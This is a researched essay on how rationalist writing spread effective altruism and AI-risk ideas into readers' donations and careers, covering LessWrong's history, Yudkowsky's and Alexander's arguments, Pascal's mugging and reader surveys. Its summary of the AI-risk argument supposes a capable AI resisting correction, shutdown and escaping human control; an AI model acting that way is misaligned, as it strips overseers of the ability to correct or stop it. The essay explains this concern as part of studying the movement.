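# How effective altruism and AI risk spread from rationalist writing into people's decisions

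## What are the rationalist forums, effective altruism and AI risk?

The rationalist community is a loose network of readers and writers who try to reason better, often with the help of probability theory. It formed around a handful of blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and is unrelated to the philosophy of Descartes. Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money and time, and the movement of people who try to do so. Both groups use "AI risk" to mean the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Since the late 2000s, readers have learned about effective altruism and AI risk from the blogs, and some have given money away, changed careers or started companies in response. It is hard to establish how much of this the writing caused, partly because the rationalist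 and effective altruist movements grew up separately and then mixed.

### From a mailing list to the AI Alignment Forum

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is the central figure in the early history of the forums. On his website, he says he works on both human rationality and artificial intelligence. The AI work came first. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* has him writing as early as 1996 about the "singularity", the point at which machines outthink people and progress becomes too fast for us to keep up with. The first email on his mailing list SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), where subscribers discussed superintelligent machines and existential risks, dates from February 2000. That July he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

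According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the subscribers disappointed him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and then went quiet to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required, hoping to find and train people who could do it. This is the community's own account, but if it is right, recruiting for AI safety was one purpose of the rationality writing from the start.

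The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was on an early list of contributors. Yudkowsky's almost daily essays there on reasoning, ethics and AI became known as The Sequences. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued at length on the blog about how suddenly an AI might become more capable than everyone else.

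In February 2009 Yudkowsky took his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write posts and vote on them. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that he also banned two subjects until the end of April: the singularity, and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. According to *Seq rerun and say no more of it*, a later summary of the post that announced the ban, Overcoming Bias had recently published too much about the singularity and too little about rationality. Regulars joked about the ban by referring to "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The site's first users therefore found discussions of rationality before they came across its founder's main worry.

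LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, when it peaked at over 15,000 page views a day, a small number given its later reputation. Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. This novel-length fan fiction, whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic, reached people who were unlikely to read an essay on probability.

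Some of LessWrong's writers then put their time into the growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some into the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Others wanted their own blogs, where they wouldn't have to consider whether a subject suited the site. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and regular LessWrong contributor, launched Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and put most of his writing there. He took the blog down in June 2020 and began its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its former level, according to *LessWrong*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site.

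A team under Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong in 2017 and rebuilt it, launching an open beta that September. *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the team's own short account, credits the relaunch with bringing the site its first full-time developers and a recovery in activity. In October 2018 the team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for newcomers to start such research, and the site was designed accordingly. Only about 50 to 100 researchers could post, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good comments to the research forum. A LessWrong reader could thus take a visible part in the field without having a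 job in it. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and still runs both sites.

### Where effective altruism came from

Effective altruism has older roots, mostly outside the blogs. In "Famine, Affluence and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone thinks they would have to wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer concluded that people with money to spare have the same duty to help strangers dying of poverty far away. From the 1990s, development economists were running randomised trials of health and anti-poverty programmes, so donors who accepted Singer's conclusion could begin to find out which programmes worked.

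GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few of them. According to its *Our Story* (2018), it began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate, but could find little useful information. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and left their jobs to do the research full time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24. If he lived modestly on an academic salary, he could donate enough over his lifetime to cure some 42,000 people, or about £1 million at that price. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young, for people willing to pledge a substantial part of their income. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* reports that it had 64 members in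 its first year, who together pledged $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers and is named after the length of a working life.

The movement still had no agreed name in late 2011, when the Oxford organisers needed a name for the charity that would house both projects. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won a vote among 17 people. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman listed eight candidates for the movement's name in *A Name for a Movement?*, among them "Smart Giving" and "Optimal Philanthropy", and "Effective Altruism" was not one of the two he favoured. Within a year it was the standard name. The phrase had also been used earlier, and forgotten, in Yudkowsky's circle. It was the title of a 2003 page on the SL4 wiki, whose writer thought that working towards the singularity did more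 good than giving to an AIDS charity.

Most early effective altruists would not have agreed. In their first community survey, in 2014, global poverty was the most popular cause. Views changed gradually, partly because of two works by philosophers, Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on shaping the far future and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Funding shifted too. In 2011, GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their partnership was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. From about 2014 it funded work on existential risk as well as on poverty and health.

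### Existential risk and the case about AI

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become. Under this definition, the damage must be permanent. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible, but Bostrom counted both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A catastrophe that left survivors could still be existential if they never regained what they had lost.

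Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now alive. Longtermists also count all the people who would otherwise have lived later, so they see even a small reduction in the risk as enormously valuable.

The argument for AI risk starts with the fact that companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at every kind of mental work, and they may succeed. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may end up with aims that nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable machine would have reason to resist correction. If it were far more capable than its makers, they might not be able to stop it. Humanity might not get a second attempt, so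 people who accept this argument want alignment solved before anyone builds such a machine.

People who worry about AI risk differ widely in how worried they are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who hold different views. Bostrom argues that the possible outcomes are so extreme, both good and bad, that alignment research has to come first. Yudkowsky thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. A reader can find Bostrom persuasive and still think Yudkowsky is overconfident.

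AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce AI risk and related dangers. It differs from AI ethics, whose researchers study harms already happening, such as biased data and unaccountable automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than four in five collaborations were within one field. Some critics on the ethics side think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting today.

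### How the groups overlap

The rationalists and the effective altruists began mixing before effective altruism had its name. Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, recalls in *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* (2025) that LessWrong was then one of the best places to discuss effective altruist ideas. Her first post there, in 2011, was about what people later called earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Ord and MacAskill were active on Felicifia, a separate forum for utilitarians, as was Carl Shulman, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias. In 2013 staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours attended a seven-day summit in the Bay Area with staff from MIRI and CFAR.

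Funders tied the institutions closer together. By July 2022 LessWrong and Lightcone had received more than $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, both of which fund work on the long-term future. A further $2 million came from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November.

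The overlap is smaller among individuals. Wise reports that a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists, and only 7% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had first learned of effective altruism through LessWrong. Both surveys rely on volunteers, so neither figure is exact, but they fit Wise's observation that most people who identify with one group do not identify with the other. The two communities barely overlap in some cities but blend together in the Bay Area.

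Their priorities differ too. One commenter on Wise's essay suggested that effective altruists start from doing good and value truth-seeking because it helps, while for rationalists it is nearly the reverse. Rationalists accuse effective altruists of caring too much about their image, and effective altruists reply that rationalists would rather play with ideas than help anyone. Some effective altruists want more distance from the rationalists. *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*, an essay on the EA Forum, grants that there may be reasons to avoid the rationalist community, such as its manners in debate or its bad press, but treats giving up its habits of reasoning as far more radical.

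Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, treats philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as one "EA formation", made up of whoever has absorbed its ideas and methods and acts on them. Venkatesh Rao has blogged alongside these people for nearly twenty years, and the label suits his concern with their combined power. It is less useful for tracing the forums' influence, because it doesn't separate a donor who came to AI risk through LessWrong from one who came to it through an Oxford philosopher.

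There are people of both kinds, and some people took both routes. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing longtermist work or might go on to do it. Of 217 respondents, 13 (6%) said they had found two of the clusters independently, often rationality and effective altruism, and only later learned that they were connected. Nobody had asked them about this, and the analyst who read their answers guessed that the true share was much higher. Losing one route might have changed very little for someone who had two separate ones.

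### Four meanings of "influence"

When people say LessWrong influenced someone, they may mean that the person first heard of an idea there, came to believe it, acted on it, or went on to change what other people do. One of these often happens without the others. Many readers know the argument about AI and reject it, and many who accept it carry on with their jobs.

Hearing about the ideas is the easiest to count, but someone still has to decide which source to credit. Someone might read all of HPMOR because a friend mentioned it, then spend months on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's analyst credited the book in such cases, reasoning that any friend could have recommended it, but conceded that this might be the wrong rule. Belief is harder to attribute to one source because people read many things and talk to each other. Actions such as donating or changing jobs leave better evidence, but it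 doesn't show why people took them.

Wise's own case shows that LessWrong could influence someone in one sense but not in another. She discovered the beginnings of effective altruism first, and it felt like coming home because she already cared about saving lives. She read LessWrong soon afterwards, in the summer of 2011, and learned to check her arguments by imagining how a rationalist critic would respond. She could truthfully say the site influenced her. By her account, it changed how she reasoned and gave her somewhere to discuss her giving, but she had the motive before she read it.

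Effects on other people are the hardest to measure and may matter most. Alexander wrote for LessWrong before he launched Slate Star Codex, and a reader who learned of AI risk from that blog may never have visited LessWrong. A full account of LessWrong's influence would include that reader, but the reader would not name LessWrong in a survey. None of the four meanings establishes counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the writing. Alexander and his readers might have found the same ideas elsewhere.

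## Why would a reader feel bound to act on an argument?

Many people agree with Singer's argument about the child in the pond but don't change how they spend their money. Yudkowsky and Alexander wrote for readers who had come to their sites to reason better, and they described agreeing without acting as a mistake in reasoning. Those readers probably found a charge of inconsistency harder to dismiss than an appeal to conscience.

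### Counting instead of feeling

Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) opens with an experiment. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they pay for a sense of having done their duty, which costs the same however many birds there are.

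The essay reports a similar pattern where human lives are at stake. When researchers multiplied the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by 600, the amount people would pay to reduce it rose only fourfold. People gave far more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees when the refugees' camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist" has to think with the part of the brain that handles zeroes on paper. He wrote this more than four years before the Oxford organisers voted on the phrase.

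One reader objected that budgets explain some of this. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, and might sensibly offer a fair share of a joint effort instead. This is a good objection, so the experiments don't show that people should give more, but they suggest that a donor can't tell which of two charities helps more people from which appeal is more moving.

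Yudkowsky's slogan for the alternative was "shut up and multiply". It comes from his January 2008 essay "Circular Altruism", which he later reworked as *Feeling Moral*. Suppose you can save 400 lives for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving none. Most people choose the certain 400. The gamble has a higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, in this case 450 lives (0.9 × 500). When the same choice is described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people prefer to gamble. Yudkowsky took the reversal as a sign that they were looking after their own feelings, and wrote that a human life matters far more than their comfort with a plan.

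The reversal is inconsistent, but choosing the certain 400 under both descriptions would not be. A person could be willing to give up 50 expected lives to avoid the chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky ruled this out by assuming in passing that each further life saved is worth as much as the one before.

He also argued that harms add up across people, so that enough hiccups would be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. Readers argued about this for years. Under *The Intuitions Behind Utilitarianism*, a companion essay, some commenters held that the total harm from tiny harms approaches a limit, so specks of dust in any number of eyes could never be as bad as fifty years of torture. Another asked why a speck in the 6,873rd person's eye should matter less than a speck in the first person's. Someone else pointed out that economists don't add one person's utility to another's, so anyone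 who does is making a moral claim and needs to argue for it. Donors can avoid most of this dispute, because to choose between two charities that prevent children's deaths, they only have to agree that more deaths are worse than fewer.

### Spending as evidence of caring

In March 2009, within weeks of opening LessWrong, Yudkowsky published *Money: The Unit of Caring*, which discusses an old puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could instead have worked an extra hour and paid someone to serve soup for five hours. Yudkowsky argued that people specialise and trade when they want to get things done, so someone who will give a cause only spare hours and old laptops isn't treating it as something that matters. He reasoned that if you would spend $5 on a burrito but not on a cause, you care less about the cause than about the burrito, and he concluded that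 someone who is never willing to spend anything on a cause does not care about it.

This argument put pressure on readers who had agreed with the earlier essays but given nothing. They could start giving, find a flaw in the argument, or admit that they cared less than they had thought. One flaw is that people who care can still fail to spend because they are poor, disorganised or weak-willed. Yudkowsky acknowledged weakness of will but left it for someone else to solve.

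The next day he made the demand easier to live with. *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* distinguishes "warm fuzzies", the glow of having helped, from "utilons", units of good actually done. Yudkowsky advised an imaginary new billionaire to buy the two separately, along with status:

- For the glow, find a struggling student about to drop out of college and anonymously give her a cheque for $10,000.
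- For status, give $100,000 to a fashionable charity and boast about it for five years.
- To do good, work out which charity offers the most expected utilons per dollar, with no regard for glow or status, and fund it until the next charity on the list becomes the better buy.

Yudkowsky thought a billionaire should spend at least twenty times as much on utilons (the good a donation does) as on fuzzies (the warm feeling of giving). He considered a 5% overhead for staying altruistic reasonable, and he counted his own small kindnesses, such as telling a neighbour that their car boot was open, as part of it. That same week, in "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", he warned that people who fight over which cause is best may reduce total giving, because donors don't treat all their money as one pot.

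Readers still disagree about the essay. After someone reposted it to the EA Forum in 2019, one commenter thought its cold tone might put ordinary donors off giving altogether, and cited a 2007 psychology paper in which people who thought analytically about charity gave less. Another replied that Yudkowsky had been writing for people already committed to the idea, and that advice like this undervalues local groups if it treats them only as a way to keep donors motivated.

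Alexander (2010) made much the same case more gently in *Efficient Charity*, which asked readers to imagine equipping themselves for a dangerous Arctic expedition on a small budget. Nobody would buy a hand-woven scarf if it meant going without a coat. Donors make this mistake all the time, he argued, because they don't see what else their money could have bought. His example was a campaign in which 11,000 British donors gave £550,000 to keep a painting, *Blue Rigi*, in a UK museum. By his estimate, the same sum spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives.

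He concluded that there is "only one best charity", meaning whichever does the most good per dollar. He admitted that there is no easy way to compare bed nets with medical research, but a donor who refuses to compare them has still made a choice. He applied the same reasoning to careers. A lawyer who leaves a $1,000-an-hour job to work at a nonprofit looks good, but may do less good than one who stays and donates the money.

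*Efficient Charity* relies on GiveWell's estimate, as Alexander reported it, that bed nets saved a child for every $500 spent. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives a figure of about $5,500 for nets. At that price, the money for *Blue Rigi* would save fewer than 200 lives. Alexander's conclusion still holds, since most people would value 200 lives above a painting, but early readers were deciding whether to act when saving a life seemed about ten times cheaper than it does now.

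Alexander made the same point more forcefully in an earlier piece, *A Modest Proposal*, which suggested using dead children as a unit of currency so that every price would show what the money could have done. A reader of a later repost thought this proved too much, writing that when people are constantly reminded of what else they could do with their money, ordinary spending comes to "feel pathologically unacceptable", especially to altruistic people.

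### Pledging aloud, and heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky also thought that his readers' habits of argument kept them from acting together. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he recalled an online appeal he had run for MIRI. People almost immediately began posting reasons not to give. Others were donating, including someone who sent $111.11 with an encouraging note, but none of them said so in public, so each donor saw only objections. At his childhood synagogue, by contrast, members called out their pledges from their seats, and anyone with doubts raised them another day.

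Yudkowsky concluded that a group that voices only disagreement gives its members a false picture of what the others think, just as a cult does when it voices only agreement. He also concluded that nothing in probability theory rules out strong feelings in a rational person. If a cause is worth the effort, he argued, people should feel its full importance and be willing to say so. He had an obvious interest in this advice, since the charity was his own. At least one reader followed it. A donor to MIRI's 2013 winter fundraiser publicly announced a $5,000 gift and cited the essay as the reason for announcing it.

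HPMOR sets a more demanding standard than any of these essays. Harry Potter explains to Hermione Granger what he calls "heroic responsibility", which goes beyond what most people consider their duty. If something bad happens, he considers it his fault, even if he followed the rules, did his best or told a teacher who promised to deal with it. A reader who adopts this standard and believes that AI might kill everyone can no longer leave the problem to governments or better-qualified researchers.

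This is an ideal of character with no built-in limit, and the arithmetic of expected value doesn't require it. Yudkowsky did include a warning in the plot, where a trusted teacher appeals to this sense of duty to talk Harry into helping a murderer escape from prison. But readers may well remember the speech better than the warning. The book has since reached many teenagers, partly because donors paid to give copies to gifted students.

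### The argument in premises

Without the lawyers and the Arctic explorers, the essays share an argument with four steps:

1. Outcomes can be compared in number. Saving ten lives is better than saving one.
2. When the results are uncertain, one should choose the option with the highest expected value.
3. Some options do far more good than others for the same money or time.
4. So one should move money or work from the weaker options to the best one.

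The last step doesn't follow unless the person wants to help others as much as possible. Singer argued that people have a duty to help. Alexander mostly left duty aside and began from what donors already say they want, to help people. If they mean it, he argued, they should want to help more people rather than fewer. This makes the argument hard to dismiss for anyone who has said they have that aim, but anyone who never held it can decline. Alexander allowed that a museum-goer who gives to a gallery for pleasure has made no mistake.

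The argument therefore works best on people who already have the goals it assumes. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, a 2015 post on the EA Forum, suggests that people who find LessWrong tend to share its outlook before they read it. The four steps also settle only where to give, not how much, so a reader could satisfy all of them by redirecting an existing £50 donation.

There is good evidence for the third premise, at least in global health. Saving a life costs much more than charities have often suggested, because most children who receive a bed net would have lived anyway. GiveWell (2017) quotes one charity that said a $10 net could save a life. GiveWell expected one grant of $7.2 million to pay for 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or roughly one life for every 940 nets. Even so, the best programmes do far more good for the same money than many alternatives. In *Feeling Moral*,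 Yudkowsky compared a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with spending the money on nets, which could save about 200 children. At today's prices the number would be nearer 130, which is still a large difference.

### Adding extinction to the comparison

The same four steps can lead a reader from fighting malaria to preventing extinction, as Bostrom had shown before LessWrong existed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. With about ten billion people around each of ten trillion stars, every second of delay in spreading would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. If simulated minds count as people, the figure is about 10<sup>29</sup> a second.

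Bostrom argued that this is a reason to put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose very little of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, should therefore put reducing existential risk ahead of every other goal.

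That conclusion depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Bostrom also considered someone who counts only people alive now or certain to be born. For that person, extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, a harm he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not automatically come first. He added that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy a vast future, they too have an enormous amount to lose, and a reason to want the technology soon.

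To get from this argument to donating to AI safety, a reader also has to accept that AI could plausibly cause extinction and that extra money or work would make this less likely. The second claim matters as much as the first.

Suppose a donor has $1,000. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the programme. At $5,000 per life, the donation would save 0.2 lives. Now suppose that spending $100 million on AI safety would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 830,000 expected lives. The donor's share of the money is one hundred-thousandth, so the donation would save 8.3 expected lives, about 40 times as many as it would through the GiveWell charity.

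The ranking reverses if the assumed cut in extinction risk is slightly more than 40 times smaller. At $5,000 a life, $100 million would save 20,000 people from malaria and similar threats. Spending the same sum on reducing extinction risk would match that if it cut the risk by about 0.00024 percentage points, or one in 415,000. Using the cost per life of GiveWell's cheapest and most expensive programmes instead, the break-even cut is between 29 and 46 times smaller than the assumed one.

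The donor's view of future people matters far more. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, cites an estimate that 625 quadrillion people could yet be born. If preventing extinction counts as saving them all, the malaria charity loses under any assumption a donor is likely to make:

| Cut in extinction risk from $100 million | Expected lives per $1,000, counting 8.3 billion people alive now | Expected lives per $1,000, counting 625 quadrillion future people |
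|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 8.3 | 625 million |
| 0.001 percentage points | 0.83 | 62.5 million |
| 0.00024 percentage points | 0.2 | 15 million |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 0.083 | 6.25 million |

GiveWell's estimates draw on field trials, but nobody has measured how much $100 million lowers the chance of extinction, and no trial could. Informed people could easily disagree about the size of that reduction by a factor of 40, so the arithmetic identifies the number in dispute but doesn't settle the matter for someone who counts only people alive today.

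In August 2010, commenters on GiveWell's blog argued over donations to reduce existential risk. One asked what would happen if a charity trying to lower the risk caused the catastrophe instead. Another recommended the "shut up and multiply" essays, and a third replied that anyone who accepts the slogan doesn't need to be confident that a donation will help, as long as they expect it to lower the risk on average. The reply is mathematically correct, but a donor who can't tell whether a project helps or harms can't estimate that average. People have since acted on arguments of this kind with bad results.

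### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself found a case in which multiplying seems to give an absurd answer. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is far larger still.

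The threat is almost certainly a lie. But expected value is calculated by multiplying the tiny probability that it is true by the number of victims, and that number is so large that the product is still enormous. One formal approach to probability treats a hypothesis as less likely if it takes a longer computer program to describe. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI built to follow such rules strictly, which would have no instinct to refuse. He had no solution and asked his readers for one.

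Some replied that the possibilities cancel out, because paying the mugger is as likely to kill people as to save them. Others answered that people carry out their threats slightly more often than chance, and with numbers this large a slight difference is enough to justify paying. Robin Hanson proposed what became known as the leverage penalty: the more people you could affect if a hypothesis were true, the less likely you should think it is that you are in that position. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such hypotheses even when they were probable enough to take seriously.

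*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a later LessWrong post, recommends ignoring chances below some threshold, but concedes that the threshold would be a little arbitrary. In a dialogue by Bostrom, Pascal hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of a vast reward. Russell (2022) continues the dialogue in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations, and the two work out how far that would protect him next time.

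There may be no fully satisfying way to reject arguments that rest on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. It requires people to give up any sure benefit for a minuscule chance of a big enough prize, it lets them pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

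Critics sometimes say that AI safety donors have fallen for Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* replies that people misuse the term for anything with high stakes, whatever its probability, and compares work on existential risk to voting. One vote rarely decides an election, yet few people think voters are being tricked. In the page's example, a $1,000 donation changes the chance of extinction by one in a billion, while the whole project changes it by one in 10,000. The donor's share is small only because the donor pays for a small part of the project. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. He objects to multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff when the whole plan is that unlikely to work, but he thinks the danger from AI is far more likely than that.

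This is a fair defence of the first row of the table, which counts people alive now. It is weaker for someone who first concludes that AI safety work almost certainly achieves nothing and then counts 625 quadrillion future people to justify it. With that many people, spending $100 million would match the malaria charity if it cut the risk by only about one in 31 trillion. The philosophy paper *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* exploits this weakness. Its mugger asks Pascal for a pint in a pub and, instead of claiming magic powers, relies on the real size of the future and the infinitesimal chance that buying a drink affects it.

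### Acting on an argument one cannot refute

In a 2009 LessWrong essay, *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Phil Goetz gave a reason to hesitate before acting on an argument, even for a reader who has found no error in it. Goetz had been reading about a journalist who spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible. Some were impossible or illegal, such as stoning adulterers, and millions of people who call the Bible the word of God ignore them without worry. Adult converts tend to be more zealous than people raised in a religion.

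Goetz argued that communities that have long lived with a dangerous idea develop blind spots that stop anyone from acting on it. The blind spots aren't logical, so a person who learns to reason consistently may remove them and keep the idea. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a later response, explains the danger in terms of logical implication. If you believe P and reasoning convinces you that P implies Q, you are committed to Q. If P was a bad idea, you were safer before you saw the connection.

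This defence also protects bad customs. Goetz's own example was Americans who believed that all people are equal but for generations did not free their slaves. Their blind spots kept them from a conclusion they should have reached. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* that it is dangerous to be "half a rationalist", and his remedy was better training in reasoning.

In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013), Alexander went further than Goetz in defending people who don't act on arguments. He described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a crank who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets. Velikovsky convinced him, then a critic convinced him that Velikovsky was obviously wrong, and then a reply to the critic convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. After several rounds of this, he decided that false arguments about ancient history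 could seem as convincing to him as true ones. He concluded that finding such an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, so he did better to keep to the standard view.

He thought most people were right to treat clever arguments this way on most subjects. Even the smartest people he knew couldn't refute Pascal's mugging, and none of them lived by it. But he made exceptions for fields in which he trusted his own judgement, and he was glad that some people never learn to set aside arguments they can't refute. He thought such people were more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but that they are also the ones who notice when something everybody believes is false.

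His policy is reasonable for one person reading about ancient Egypt. It is harder to apply to AI, where ignoring a sound argument could also be a serious mistake, and a general distrust of arguments can't show which ones are sound. It seems more useful to ask how much harm an error would do and whether one could undo it. If GiveWell is wrong about bed nets, a donor has lost some money. A student thinking of abandoning a degree because of an argument first read last month has more to lose, and has good reason to wait and to ask people who disagree.

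One person who skipped that step told the story in a comment under *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*. As a first-year college student in 2009–10, before hearing of effective altruism, the commenter decided to give some money away, wondered how much, and concluded that the right answer was everything beyond what bare survival required. The commenter drank seven cups of tea a day to keep off hunger, ate other people's leftovers and sewed patches over the holes in old clothes. Looking back, the commenter thought the patches had not been worth the time, since basic clothes and shoes are cheap.

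## How many readers hold these ideas, and do they give money?

Very few readers go as far as the student who lived on tea and leftovers. The best evidence about the rest comes from surveys of the blogs' readers, which also include people who read the arguments and did nothing. Alexander ran five surveys of LessWrong readers between 2009 and 2014, and 166 people answered the first. Volunteers then took over. In 2016 they collected 3,083 answers, partly by seeking out readers who had moved to other blogs. Only 61 people answered in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Alexander also surveys readers of his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 of them.

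Newer figures are scarce. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) gives late January 2026 as the planned publication date for its analysis, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's running list, doesn't include it. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists the blog's posts up to April, doesn't show a new reader survey either.

### Who calls themselves an effective altruist?

Among people who answered the question, the shares were:

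| Survey | People who took the survey | "Yes" | "Sorta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2013 | 1,636 | 35% | not offered |
| LessWrong 2016 | 3,083 | 39% | not offered |
| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | 28% | 35% |
| LessWrong 2024 | 279 | 26% | 31% |
| ACX 2025 | 5,975 | 12% | 33% |

The apparent fall after 2016 may come from a change in the question. The earlier surveys allowed only yes or no. The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked whether people belonged to the effective altruist community and also offered "sorta", which more people chose than "yes". Some people may also have dropped the label after FTX collapsed in 2022, but the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

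The share of readers who call themselves effective altruists depends a lot on who answers the survey. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 41% of the 837 Slate Star Codex readers did. In 2025, only 12% of respondents to the survey run by the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), did, or 45% counting those who answered "sorta". The 2016 respondents had found a long questionnaire on LessWrong, whereas every ACX subscriber gets an email about Alexander's survey, so the ACX respondents are probably much closer to the blog's ordinary readership.

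Many readers approve of effective altruism without joining it. According to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, 89% of respondents knew what it was and 79% had a positive or mostly positive opinion of it. Only 39% called themselves effective altruists, and 18% took part in the community. The share who called themselves effective altruists was higher, at half, among those who went to LessWrong meetups.

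### How worried are readers about AI?

For years, most readers of Yudkowsky's site did not think AI was the most likely way for civilisation to end. In 2013 Alexander asked them which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. 14% chose "unfriendly AI", meaning an AI whose aims conflict with ours. Engineered pandemics came first with 23%, and environmental collapse was slightly ahead of AI. By 2016 AI had risen to 17%, still behind engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents chose only the most likely disaster, so someone could choose AI and still think such a disaster very unlikely.

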